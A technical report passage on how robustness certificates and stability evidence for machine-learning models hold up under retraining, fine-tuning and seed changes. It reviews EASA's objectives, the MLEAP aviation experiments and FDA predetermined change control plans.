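### How much of a certificate survives retraining?

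The two properties are connected when retraining moves the scores only slightly. Suppose it moves every class score at an input by at most η. In the worst case, the top score falls by η and the runner-up rises by η, so a margin of m shrinks to m − 2η. If the new scores are also L-Lipschitz, the margin bound guarantees that the new model keeps the decision for all changes smaller than

(m − 2η) / (2L)

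With m = 0.6 and L = 2, the safe radius falls from 0.15 to 0.10 when η = 0.1, and to zero when η = 0.3.

L must hold for the new model, and retraining may have changed it. If L has risen to 4, the radius is only 0.05. The manufacturer can still use the old L if it knows that retraining changed the scores by at most η at every input in the region, not just at the centre. The old L then limits the effect of changing the input, and η limits the effect of retraining.

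η is usually unknown before retraining. Algorithmic stability does not provide it, because β bounds the change in the loss rather than in each score, and only when one training example changes. About one decision in ten differed between Summers and Dinneen's retrained networks. A decision can change only if some score moves by at least half the margin, so η is probably too large for the formula to guarantee anything for many inputs.

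After retraining, the manufacturer can measure η at any input by running both models on it. But it still needs either a value of L for the new model or a bound on η across the whole region, and bounding η requires a proof about both networks at once. Either can take as much work as certifying the new model directly, so the manufacturer normally has to recompute the certificate.

Reusing a certificate is more realistic after a smaller modification. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, adapted randomized smoothing for this purpose. Let ζ be an upper limit on the probability that the old and modified classifiers give a noisy copy of the input different labels. If the winning label had probability p before, it still has at least p − ζ, so the certified radius is

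σ × Φ⁻¹(p − ζ)

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, the original radius is 0.50. With ζ = 0.01 it falls to 0.46. Ugare and colleagues found that ζ averaged 0.01 or less after they stored the weights of two large networks in 8 bits, or removed the smallest 10 per cent of the weights. They still had to run the modified network on noisy copies to estimate ζ, but a probability close to zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one close to a half, so their method was up to 4.1 times as fast as certifying the modified network from scratch.

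The experiments tested compressed networks, not retrained ones. If ζ were 0.1, close to the churn that Summers and Dinneen measured between retrained networks on clean images, the radius would fall to 0.29.

### Does robust training reduce algorithmic stability?

Adversarial training is a common way to make a network more robust. For each training image, the program searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. In theory, this makes training less stable.

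With a smooth, convex loss, an ordinary training step on the same example never moves two runs further apart, but an adversarial training step can. For example, suppose a model outputs w × x and is trained with squared error on the input x = 0, for which the right answer is 1. An attacker can change x by up to 0.1.

1. One run has w = 0.001. The worst change is to x = −0.1, and a step of size 0.05 moves the weight to −0.009.
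2. The other run has w = −0.001. The worst change is now to x = +0.1, and the same step moves the weight to +0.009.
3. The distance between the runs has grown from 0.002 to 0.018. Without the attacker, neither weight would have moved.

The loss under attack has a kink at w = 0, where the worst change switches direction. In *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) analysed how such kinks affect two runs whose training sets differ in one example. With step size α, T steps and n examples, the upper bound on the distance between the two sets of weights grows as αT/n in ordinary training. Adversarial training adds a term that grows as α√T, and they constructed a case in which the distance grows at this rate. For one pass through 10,000 examples with α = 0.01, ignoring constants, the ordinary term is 0.01 and the additional term is 1.

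Very small steps would restore stability, but training on 10,000 examples would take about 100 million steps of size one millionth, which Xing and colleagues consider impractical. They propose adding random noise to the weights and inputs during training, so that the program rarely lands on a kink. They prove this helps in simple models such as linear regression, and their experiments suggest it also helps deep networks.

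Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, object that this bound does not depend on ε, the size of the permitted change. As ε approaches zero, adversarial training becomes ordinary training, so the extra term should disappear. For a convex loss, they limit the expected gap between training and test loss, both under attack, to

(2L × L_z × ε + 2L²/n) × αT

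Here L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and L_z limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the input. If both are 1 and n is 10,000, the term containing ε is the larger one once ε exceeds 0.0001. That term grows with every step, and more training data does not reduce it.

This offers an explanation for robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found on four image collections that training too long seriously harms a network's performance under attack on new images, although it usually does little harm to ordinary networks. No other remedy the paper tested on its own did much better than stopping early. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under attack on test images fell faster when ε was larger. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) likewise found no robust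 overfitting when the training attack was weak.

An upper limit that grows with time does not prove that instability causes the overfitting, and the details of the attack may also matter. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* attributes robust overfitting to the sign function in a standard attack. At each step, the attack moves every pixel up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of the slope. When a slope is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can therefore reverse the direction in which the pixel moves, as in the example above.

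Lower algorithmic stability need not mean lower retraining stability, because the bounds concern the worst case for one changed example. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, measured something closer to retraining stability. They trained networks on separate halves of the data and compared their predicted class probabilities. As ε increased, the variation between networks rose and then fell on all three image collections tested. It peaked near the point where the networks could no longer fit all the attacked training images. Beyond that point, stronger adversarial training made the networks more alike, but less accurate because their average prediction moved further from the right answer.

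### Robustness as another explanation of generalisation

Learning theorists also use "robustness" for a property of training algorithms. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, define an algorithm as robust if the model it produces has similar losses on a training example and on any new example that resembles it. More exactly, it must be possible to divide all possible examples into K regions so that the two losses differ by at most τ whenever both examples fall into the same region. According to *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022), the resulting limit on the gap between training and test error is proportional to

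τ + √(K/n)

With 100 regions (K = 100) and 10,000 examples, the second term is 0.1. But if a model has ten inputs, far fewer than an image has, and each needs five ranges, K is about 9.8 million and the term is 31. This makes the bound uninformative for losses between 0 and 1.

Algorithmic stability and robustness in Xu and Mannor's sense are two separate ways to show that a model will perform well on new data. Stability compares models trained on different training sets, while robustness compares different examples under the same model. Xu and Mannor prove that a weak version of their robustness property is necessary and sufficient for generalisation. The stronger version is not necessary, because a model that generalises well may come from an algorithm that is not robust, as *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out.

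The lasso, an example of a robust algorithm, can be unstable. It is a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to set many weights to zero. If two sensors nearly always agree in the training data, the lasso may give all the weight to the one that fits slightly better, and a single training example can change which one that is. Suppose the output equals the chosen sensor's reading. Noise of up to 0.05 in the readings then changes the output by at most 0.05, whichever sensor the model uses. But if ice blocks one sensor and the two read 0.8 and 0.2, retraining could change the output from 0.8 to 0.2.

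### Does robustness vary with the seed?

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested whether a manufacturer that certifies one network can expect a similar result from a network trained with another seed. They trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in images of Mars, all without special training for robustness. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each network, giving it five minutes per image to prove that the label could not change.

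| Task | Largest change per pixel | Average share proved | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The digit networks' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so it gave almost no warning of these differences.

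The chosen limit on the permitted change probably exaggerates the differences between networks. The average share of digits proved robust falls from 82 to 22 per cent when the limit grows by a third, so a modest difference between two networks' provable radii can produce a large difference in the share proved. An unproved image may also still be robust, because the solver may have run out of time. Changes this small rarely fool a digit classifier, so much of the variation may come from how easy the networks are to verify. This would still matter to a manufacturer whose evidence depends on the proofs.

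Choosing the seed with the best result may not help, because its advantage may not carry over to other images. Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether the networks with more proofs on one half also had more on the other. For digits the correlation was at least 0.97, so the differences between networks were real. In Jordan's accuracy results, by contrast, an advantage on one half of the test images almost vanished on the other. For Mars frost the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.83, but there were only ten networks and 50 images in each half, so chance could explain much of why it was weaker.

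Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness. The largest gain was 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The comparison is only suggestive, because robust training may vary less between seeds than ordinary training does.

Studies that measure robustness without proofs have found smaller differences between seeds. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compared digit classifiers trained from five random seeds, with and without adversarial training. The distance from an image to the nearest successful attack varied less when the seed changed than when the image changed. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) trained a detector to recognise AI-written text even when it had been disguised. Across five seeds, its balanced accuracy on about 54,000 texts averaged 92.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.75 percentage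 points.

According to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), disagreement between models can make attacks harder, because an input designed to fool one model may not fool another that is about equally accurate. This may help an operator that runs several different models, but not one whose aircraft all carry the same frozen detector.

### Does robustness survive fine-tuning?

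Many developers fine-tune an existing network, which means they train it further on data for their own task. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked robustness during fine-tuning in 231 models, using seven fine-tuning methods. The starting network was a vision transformer trained on 14 million ordinary photographs, without adversarial training.

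On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, accuracy with several of the methods rose to about 90 per cent within 1,000 steps. Accuracy against attacks that changed each pixel by up to 1/255 reached about 25 per cent after 400 steps and then fell to about 10 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that the network first adapts its general knowledge to the task, and later learns patterns that predict the label but are easy for an attacker to alter. The decline was smaller on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes the network had already learned.

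Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches when the model was fine-tuned on photographs, rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. Testing on such images would therefore not have revealed the loss of resistance to attacks.

*BIRD* (2025) notes that robust networks often lose their robustness when developers fine-tune them on new data. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers pruned an adversarially trained network and then fine-tuned it. Robustness fell much faster than accuracy, even when the fine-tuning was adversarial.

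Adding adversarial training only during fine-tuning is also unreliable. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) found that networks often adapted poorly to the new task, even when the attacks were small, because they began to learn it only late in training.

Efforts to reduce churn can themselves damage robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* studied seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers that were already robust. When a more robust classifier replaced a less robust one, about 2 to 6 per cent of test images lost their protection: no attack had succeeded against the old classifier, but one succeeded against the new. The researchers then fine-tuned the new classifiers in ten such updates, using three methods that all try to preserve the old one's correct answers:

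| Fine-tuning method | Average fall in negative flips | Average rise in error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 1.6 points | 15.1 points |
| Attacked images | 1.1 points | 4.4 points |
| Attacked images, also imitating the more robust new classifier | 1.0 point | 0.3 points |

In the worst case, fine-tuning on ordinary images cut negative flips from 3.3 to 1.1 per cent but raised the error rate under attack from 41 to 84 per cent. A manufacturer that measured only churn and accuracy would have considered this update a success. The higher error under attack may be due to the ordinary images rather than the attempt to preserve old answers, since fine-tuning on such images can reduce robustness by itself.

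Robustness is easier to keep if the weights do not change. Some transformers can adapt to a new task from a few worked examples in their input, without changing their weights. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, after adversarial training on many tasks, a single such transformer can approach the best possible robustness on a new task without further adversarial training. Ordinary training does not achieve this, however many tasks and examples the transformer receives. The proof covers a simplified type of transformer and artificial data in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. Such data are much simpler than runway photographs.

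## Why does a safety case need separate evidence for each?

A safety case needs separate evidence for robustness and stability because each kind can expose a hazard that the other misses. Robustness tests show how one frozen model responds to changed inputs, while repeated training shows what kind of models the manufacturer's process tends to produce.

Suppose a manufacturer trains 20 runway detectors, finds that they agree on 99.5 per cent of clear images, and never tests them in haze. All 20 may fail to detect the runway in haze, because they all learned from clear images. If so, whichever detector the manufacturer ships will fail in haze on every aircraft in the fleet.

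Now suppose the manufacturer trains a detector and tests it thoroughly in haze, where it works well. A year later it adds images of a new airport and retrains. The new detector has the same average score on clear images but fails to detect the runway in haze. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this from the old detector's test records, because they describe the result of only one training run.

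### EASA's objectives in order

EASA's concept paper divides this evidence among numbered objectives, where LM stands for learning management and IMP for implementation. The numbers below come from the second issue, and the proposed third issue changes at least one of them.

Under LM-02, the applicant chooses metrics and acceptable levels for robustness and stability and records them in the planning documents. EASA sets no figures because they depend on the use, but it wants the disturbance in a stability metric to be representative of the ODD. Fixing the level early helps, because a manufacturer that has already seen its model's box move 14 pixels in haze can easily justify a limit of 15.

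An acceptable level need not be the same in both directions. For networks with numerical outputs, Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives each output i a lower limit lᵢ(x) and an upper limit uᵢ(x). The requirement is that

max(fᵢ(z) − uᵢ(x), lᵢ(x) − fᵢ(z)) ≤ 0

for every output i and every input z within 5 per cent of x. Suppose a network estimates that a bearing will last another 100 hours. The applicant might let a disturbance lower the estimate to 80 hours but raise it only to 105, since overestimating the bearing's life is the more dangerous error.

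LM-07-SL (SL for supervised learning) requires evidence that the training process is reproducible. EASA connects this with variance, which its *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the full report of the MLEAP project, defines as the average squared distance between the outputs of models trained on different data sets and the average output of all such models. If five detectors place the left edge of the runway box at pixels 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the average is 100 and the variance is 2. If the true edge is at 106, the squared bias is 36, so the detectors are wrong even though they are reproducible.

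The applicant can estimate variance by training on resampled data, for example with the bootstrap. However, LM-08, which checks the selected model against the planned levels, suggests measuring the mean and variance of the model's error on the training data instead. Read literally, this needs only one training run, so it would not show how much a second run might differ.

LM-11 covers the stability of the learning algorithm. Its wording is milder than that of the objectives that follow, since the applicant has to provide "an analysis" rather than a verification. EASA lists the changes to consider, from replaced data points to new random seeds, but specifies neither a number of training runs nor a permitted difference. The MLEAP team proposes a formula. If two training sets S and S′ have more than N examples in common, then

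|P(A(S)) − P(A(S′))| < ε

where P is the trained model's performance on a fixed test set. This is easy to measure but weaker than retraining stability, because it compares only overall performance. An applicant could also report churn at almost no extra cost, because the same training runs supply the data.

LM-12 covers the stability of the trained model. The applicant must verify that disturbances such as sensor noise do not disrupt the output anywhere in the ODD, including at singular points, edge cases and corner cases. LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. It adds out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs but also includes the same singular points, edge cases and corner cases, so the two objectives overlap. The applicant can use an image taken in rare but permitted fog for both. For LM-12, the applicant reports whether noise changed the output, and for LM-13,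 how well the model performs on such images.

A later check, LM-16, includes evaluating performance for every pair of ODD parameters. If an applicant splits each of six parameters into five ranges, there are 375 pairs of ranges to cover, compared with 15,625 combinations across all six parameters. The tests may therefore miss a fault that occurs only when three parameters are extreme at once.

The two kinds of evidence are closely connected in practice. For example, one of EASA's suggestions for LM-13 is to use a solver to find adversarial inputs, add these to the training data and retrain. The retrained model may well be more robust, but it is a new model, so the earlier results for LM-12 and LM-13 do not apply to it. EASA also warns that such iterations may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new one.

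The remaining objectives concern the inference model. For IMP-06, the applicant lists the properties that conversion must preserve and verifies that it has preserved them. IMP-09 repeats LM-12 on the inference model, and IMP-10 repeats most of LM-13 but does not mention adversarial inputs. An attack that narrowly fails on the trained model could succeed if conversion slightly shifts the scores, so it seems prudent to repeat the adversarial tests too. According to the MLEAP team, an earlier report by EASA and the company Daedalean was stricter and treated the converted network as a separate model that must go through every verification step. No IMP objective repeats LM-11, presumably because conversion normally involves no training.

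### Which methods suit which property?

Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues compare three types of method in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary. Statistical methods compute metrics on test data, and formal methods use mathematical proofs. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely partly on human judgement.

| Property | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Suitable | Not suitable | Not suitable |
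| Stability of the trained model | Suitable | Suitable | Possible, with limited confidence |
| Stability of the inference model | Suitable | Suitable | Possible, with limited confidence |
| Robustness in corner cases | Suitable | Possible, combined with statistics | Possible for specific catastrophic scenarios |
| Reachability | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |

Only statistical methods are suitable for the training algorithm, and in practice this means training the model many times. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker later computed guarantees that are a partial exception for small networks.

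These ratings are a first assessment of suitability, not a result of the experiments. After its experiments, the team recommends training on different slices of the data for LM-11 and formal methods for LM-12. For LM-13, it recommends statistical tests at the edge of the ODD, or tests on dangerous scenarios that only an expert would think of.

EASA and Collins Aerospace had already tried formal methods in a joint project, ForMuLA, which reported in 2023. They applied proofs to the stability, robustness and intended behaviour of a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for ground-based maintenance. They found the methods useful for several of EASA's objectives but concluded that the tools need further development to handle models with many inputs.

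Robustness tests can also reveal faults in the training data. When the MLEAP team tested a network that classifies heart rhythms, several of the recordings whose classification changed under small disturbances turned out to be mislabelled.

### What happened on three aviation functions

MLEAP's most complete results are for a network intended to help inspectors by finding dents in photographs of aircraft. The project's target is 95 per cent accuracy. The network is a version of the widely used YOLOv5 detector and has more than 21 million parameters. Proofs took a lot of computation with its original activation function, so the team substituted a simpler one and retrained the network.

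The substitution changed which dents the network could find. The data set has two classes of dent, dent_al and dent_lb. The team measured average precision, which combines how many dents a network finds with how many of its boxes are right. After the substitution, average precision rose from 52 to 80 per cent on dent_al and fell from 67 to 15 per cent on dent_lb.

For LM-11, the team looked only at fine-tuning. The initial training, on 330,000 everyday photographs, took four days, while fine-tuning on 3,695 aircraft images took a few minutes. The team repeated the fine-tuning, removing more of the aircraft images each time. Precision on dent_al stayed at about 55 per cent even with more than 60 per cent of the images removed. Precision on dent_lb was unstable and rose sharply when about 70 per cent of the images were gone. The team does not find such large changes surprising, because precision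 on dent_lb had started at only about 10 per cent.

For LM-12, the team used Saimple, a formal verification tool from consortium member Numalis, on 48 images in which the network had correctly identified 37 of 63 dents. When every pixel in and around a box could change by one brightness level, the tool proved that the network kept all its boxes, including the wrong ones. For larger changes, the computed bounds were too loose to be meaningful.

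The proofs also showed which boxes were fragile. YOLO gives each box an "objectness" score for how likely it is to contain an object. One box's score could vary only between 0.9296 and 0.9297, but another's could vary between 0.4477 and 0.4616. If the software displayed only boxes scoring at least 0.45, a change of one brightness level might remove the second dent's box from the inspector's screen.

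For LM-13, the team tested the original network on 522 test images altered with blur, noise and extra brightness, at up to nine levels of intensity. Performance on dent_al collapsed under every type of change. Performance on dent_lb held up somewhat better under blur and noise, but one type of blur still reduced it to about 30 per cent. The team does not state which intensities an inspector's camera would produce, so the results do not establish how often this weakness would matter.

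Retraining was much harder for speech recognition, which here means transcribing radio messages between controllers and pilots. The larger network has 317 million parameters and did not fit in the memory of the project's graphics processor. A single training run on ordinary processors would have taken an estimated 2,000 days. A smaller version took 10 hours, but its word error rate (the number of errors divided by the number of words spoken) was about 100 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the initial model. The team concluded that LM-11 cannot be applied without powerful computers, and that an auditor might need access to the applicant's computers or equivalent ones.

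Testing changed inputs was easier. The team shortened 3,595 recordings to simulate faster speech, and two recognisers performed fairly well until the recordings were about a quarter shorter. But on speakers with German, Swiss German and Swiss French accents, one of them had word error rates of 88 to 91 per cent at the original speed. A further robustness test would reveal little about such a recogniser, because its performance could hardly get worse.

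The third function was the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The team could not test LM-11 because it had only the finished networks, not the training process. For LM-12 it used an exact solver, which proved seven of ten properties and found counterexamples to the other three. The team considers separate tests for LM-13 unnecessary because, with only five inputs, a proof can cover the whole ODD, including edge and corner cases. However, LM-13 also includes inputs from outside the ODD, which such a proof does not cover.

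### A safety argument for the dent detector

The table outlines an argument for a tablet tool that marks dents for an inspector. The overall claim is that the tool finds at least 95 per cent of reportable dents under ordinary permitted conditions. The other thresholds are invented, and a real applicant would derive them from the safety assessment. Closed-loop stability does not apply because the tool does not control anything.

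| Property | Claim and acceptance threshold | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining stability | Every retrained version finds at least 98% of the dents that the approved version finds | 20 complete training runs with new seeds and resampled images, compared dent by dent | Changes that occur in only a few retrainings per hundred |
| Input robustness, nominal conditions | The tool finds at least 95% of test dents and provably keeps them under noise of up to 3 brightness levels | Tests and proofs on 1,000 images from across the ODD | Conditions between the test images |
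| Input robustness, adverse conditions | The tool finds at least 90% of dents at the worst permitted blur and glare | Altered photographs, and real ones taken in poor light | Combinations that nobody tested |
| Agreement after conversion | The tablet version draws the same boxes, to within 1 pixel | Both versions run on every test image | Near-ties that the test images do not include |
| Stability in service | The share of dents found falls by at most 2 points a year | Inspectors check a random sample of aircraft each month without the tool | Dents that the inspectors also miss |

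MLEAP's network would fail this argument. It found 37 of 63 dents, or 59 per cent, so even a perfect proof for those 37 would leave it far below 95 per cent. The proofs also covered one brightness level rather than three. The original network's results under blur suggest that it would also miss the adverse threshold unless the permitted blur were very slight.

The retraining claim would remain undecided, because the team compared overall precision rather than individual dents and repeated only the fine-tuning. Repeating only the fine-tuning is reasonable if every future version will start from the same pre-trained weights. Otherwise, the team would need to repeat the whole training, and 20 complete runs would take 80 days on the project's server. Even then, there would be an 82 per cent chance of missing a change that occurs in 1 per cent of retrainings.

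The results also could not support a single safety case, because they come from two networks that detect different dents. The proofs apply to the modified network, and the blur tests were run on the original. An assessor who read only the headings "stability" and "robustness" might assume that both sets of results were about the same network.

A safety case without the retraining row could also miss the effect of changing the activation function. The manufacturer could have shipped the original network with good evidence on dent_lb, then switched to the simpler function in the next version to save computing time, and average precision on dent_lb would have fallen from 67 to 15 per cent. If the case lacked the robustness rows instead, the manufacturer could show that 20 versions find the same dents in sharp photographs, but all of them might fail on photographs blurred by the inspector's shaking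 hand.

### Does training variation matter if only one model flies?

A manufacturer could object that LM-11 is irrelevant to safety because passengers are exposed only to the model on board, not to others that training could have produced. The objection is strong. Factories need evidence about their process partly because each casting differs slightly, but every copy of a frozen model is identical. If 30,000 independent and representative tests of the shipped detector produce no failure, they support the same claim about its failure rate whether the manufacturer trained it carefully or got lucky. Repeated training is also expensive, and the money might improve safety more if spent on testing the shipped model in more conditions.

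One reply is that luck can distort the test result itself. Suppose a manufacturer trains 20 detectors that all have a true error rate of 5 per cent, tests each on the same 522 images and ships the one with the lowest measured error rate. By Jordan's approximate formula, the measured error rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the lowest of the 20 would typically be about 3.7 per cent. With 10,000 images, it would be about 4.7 per cent. The manufacturer can correct this by testing the chosen detector once on fresh images, and EASA already requires a test set independent of the data used for training and selection. This reply justifies recording how many models the manufacturer tried, but it does not by itself justify LM-11.

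Tests of one model support only weak conclusions about untested conditions. For example, the accuracy of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers on ordinary test images did not clearly indicate how each would perform on pixelated ones. A manufacturer could test the shipped model on pixelated images, but only if someone thought of pixelation.

Retrained models can help find such gaps, even without correct answers. Suppose the shipped dent detector and a retrained one each misclassify 1 per cent of the labelled test images. Churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, so on similar images it should be at most 2 per cent. The manufacturer then runs both models on 10,000 unlabelled photographs from airline hangars, and they disagree on 600, or 6 per cent. Their error rates on these photographs must therefore average at least 3 per cent. The shipped model may be the better of the two,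 but the manufacturer can no longer assume that its 1 per cent error rate holds in hangars. Inspectors can examine the 600 photographs to see which model is usually wrong. This method will not find errors that both models share, such as missing a type of dent that was absent from all the training data.

Testing alone cannot realistically confirm that a critical function meets a target of one failure in a billion, so the safety case has to rely partly on confidence in how the developers built the model. That confidence is hard to justify if repeating the same process produces a model that behaves quite differently.

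EASA does not accept the objection even when an applicant buys a finished model. The applicant may rely on the supplier's documentation for LM-11, but if that is insufficient, the applicant must meet the objective itself. This could be a serious obstacle, because the applicant may not have the training data or the computers to repeat the training.

The objection is most convincing for a low-criticality tool with a large, fresh test set and no planned updates. A few training runs may then be enough for LM-11. But most manufacturers will eventually want to update their model, if only to add new aircraft types or correct known errors. A manufacturer that has studied only the shipped model will not learn how much retraining changes the model's decisions until it has a replacement to approve.

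## What happens to an approval when the model is retrained?

Retraining produces a different model, so most of the evidence behind the old approval no longer applies. The manufacturer can submit the new version for review. Under some rules, it can instead agree on limits with the regulator in advance and release any retrained version that stays within them.

### Which evidence still counts?

Test results and proofs about the old weights lapse, but evidence about the training process or the intended use may still count.

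| Evidence for the old version | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Test scores, with or without disturbances | Lapse |
| Robustness certificates | Lapse, unless the manufacturer can bound how far the scores moved |
| Agreement between trained and inference model | The result lapses, but the conversion method and tolerances can stay |
| Performance in service | Describes only the old version |
| Repeated training runs | Still count if the process is unchanged and the new data are similar |
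| ODD, requirements and acceptance limits | Still count if the intended use is unchanged |

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes the certification scheme of the testing company TÜV Austria. The scheme requires a statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements, and a test on independent samples. After retraining, the manufacturer can keep the definition and the requirements but has to repeat the test. If the developers used the old samples to decide what to change, the new test needs new samples.

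Repeated training runs help a reviewer judge an update. Suppose a manufacturer did 20 earlier runs, and each resulting model got wrong between 0.5 and 0.9 per cent of the images that the approved version gets right. An update that gets 0.8 per cent wrong is within the usual variation, but 3 per cent suggests that the new data changed the model in a way not seen in the earlier runs.

To say what has changed, the manufacturer needs exact records of both versions. EASA requires applicants to keep the collected data, the training, validation and test sets, and the data-processing tools under version and change control. An impact analysis then traces each difference to the evidence it affects. The second issue of EASA's concept paper sets out the results for four kinds of change, where "reuse" means that the applicant can take credit for earlier work:

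| Change | Example | Data | Trained model | Inference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | A function approved for one airport moves to another | Repeat | Mostly repeat | Mostly repeat |
| Application | An aircraft detector must now detect drones | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Development environment | A newer version of the training software | Mostly reuse | Repeat | Repeat |
| Inference platform | A new processor on board | Mostly reuse | Mostly reuse | Repeat |

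EASA's table has no row for retraining a runway detector on more images of the same airports. This change resembles the first row because the data are new, and the third because the weights are new. In both rows, the applicant has to repeat the analysis of the learning algorithm's stability and the stability and robustness tests on the trained model. The applicant cannot automatically reuse its earlier training runs as evidence under the table, though it could reasonably argue that they still describe an unchanged training process. If only the processor changes, these results remain valid and the applicant concentrates on the inference model.

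There is less guidance on what happens after approval. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or relies on processes that developers and operators lead.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency's rules evaluate a device at one point in time and assume that it will stay largely the same. Later changes generally require another submission. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative for AI, the predetermined change control plan, which has three parts:

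- The **Description of Modifications** lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans, such as retraining on images from additional scanners.
- The **Modification Protocol** explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement each change.
- The **Impact Assessment** sets out the effects of the changes, including their risks.

The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which followed a final version from December 2024. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA treats an authorised plan as a technological characteristic of the device.

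Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a change still needs a new submission if it falls outside the plan or misses its acceptance criteria. The guidance leaves those criteria largely to the manufacturer and the reviewer. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) complain in *AEGIS* that neither American nor European rules specify which metrics should trigger an update or a return to the old version, or what thresholds separate acceptable from unacceptable performance.

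Most AI devices do not have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4 per cent) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 (16.7 per cent) of 168 devices from 2024.

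These counts are hard to reconcile. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024, but the 2024 count includes 15 radiology devices. The public records may be part of the reason, because the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary for nine of the 34.

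The published summaries of the plans are also incomplete. In Dabek's study, 72 per cent included all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. Of the devices with a notification plan, 70 per cent relied on changes to the labelling or instructions and 30 per cent on direct correspondence, so a doctor who does not reread the instructions may not notice that the model has changed. In the radiology review, no public summary described continuous performance monitoring or predefined drift triggers for retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but hospitals cannot check whether they do.

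### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised version 1 together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers produced version 2 under that plan by adding a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the system falls back on version 1.

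The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets of more than 30 per cent sensitivity (the share of IPF patients it identifies) and more than 80 per cent specificity (the share of other patients it clears). The developers also had to show that neither figure had fallen by 10 percentage points or more. They tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent and specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent, and the two versions gave the same result for 96.7 per cent of patients.

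The paper does not report negative flips, but they can be worked out from its figures. Version 1 was right about 222 patients and version 2 about 228, and they disagreed on ten, so version 2 must have corrected eight errors and introduced two. The developers calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the patients, and the intervals for the changes in sensitivity and specificity both extend slightly below zero. This is possible only if version 2 made at least one new error among patients with IPF and at least one among those without it. It therefore missed one IPF patient whom version 1 had identified, and gave one false positive that version 1 had not.

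Two negative flips in 300 patients is a rate of 0.7 per cent, although with so few patients the true rate could be as high as 2.4 per cent. The significance test would not have revealed a problem. Its reported p-value of 1.00 is consistent with comparing how many positive results each version gave, which was 63 for both. Comparing how often each version was right would give a p-value of about 0.11.

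Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that improvements like this could previously take years to reach patients, and that comparing two versions on known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for each revision. They acknowledge that reusing the same 300 patients is not a new independent validation.

### Substantial modification under the EU's AI Act

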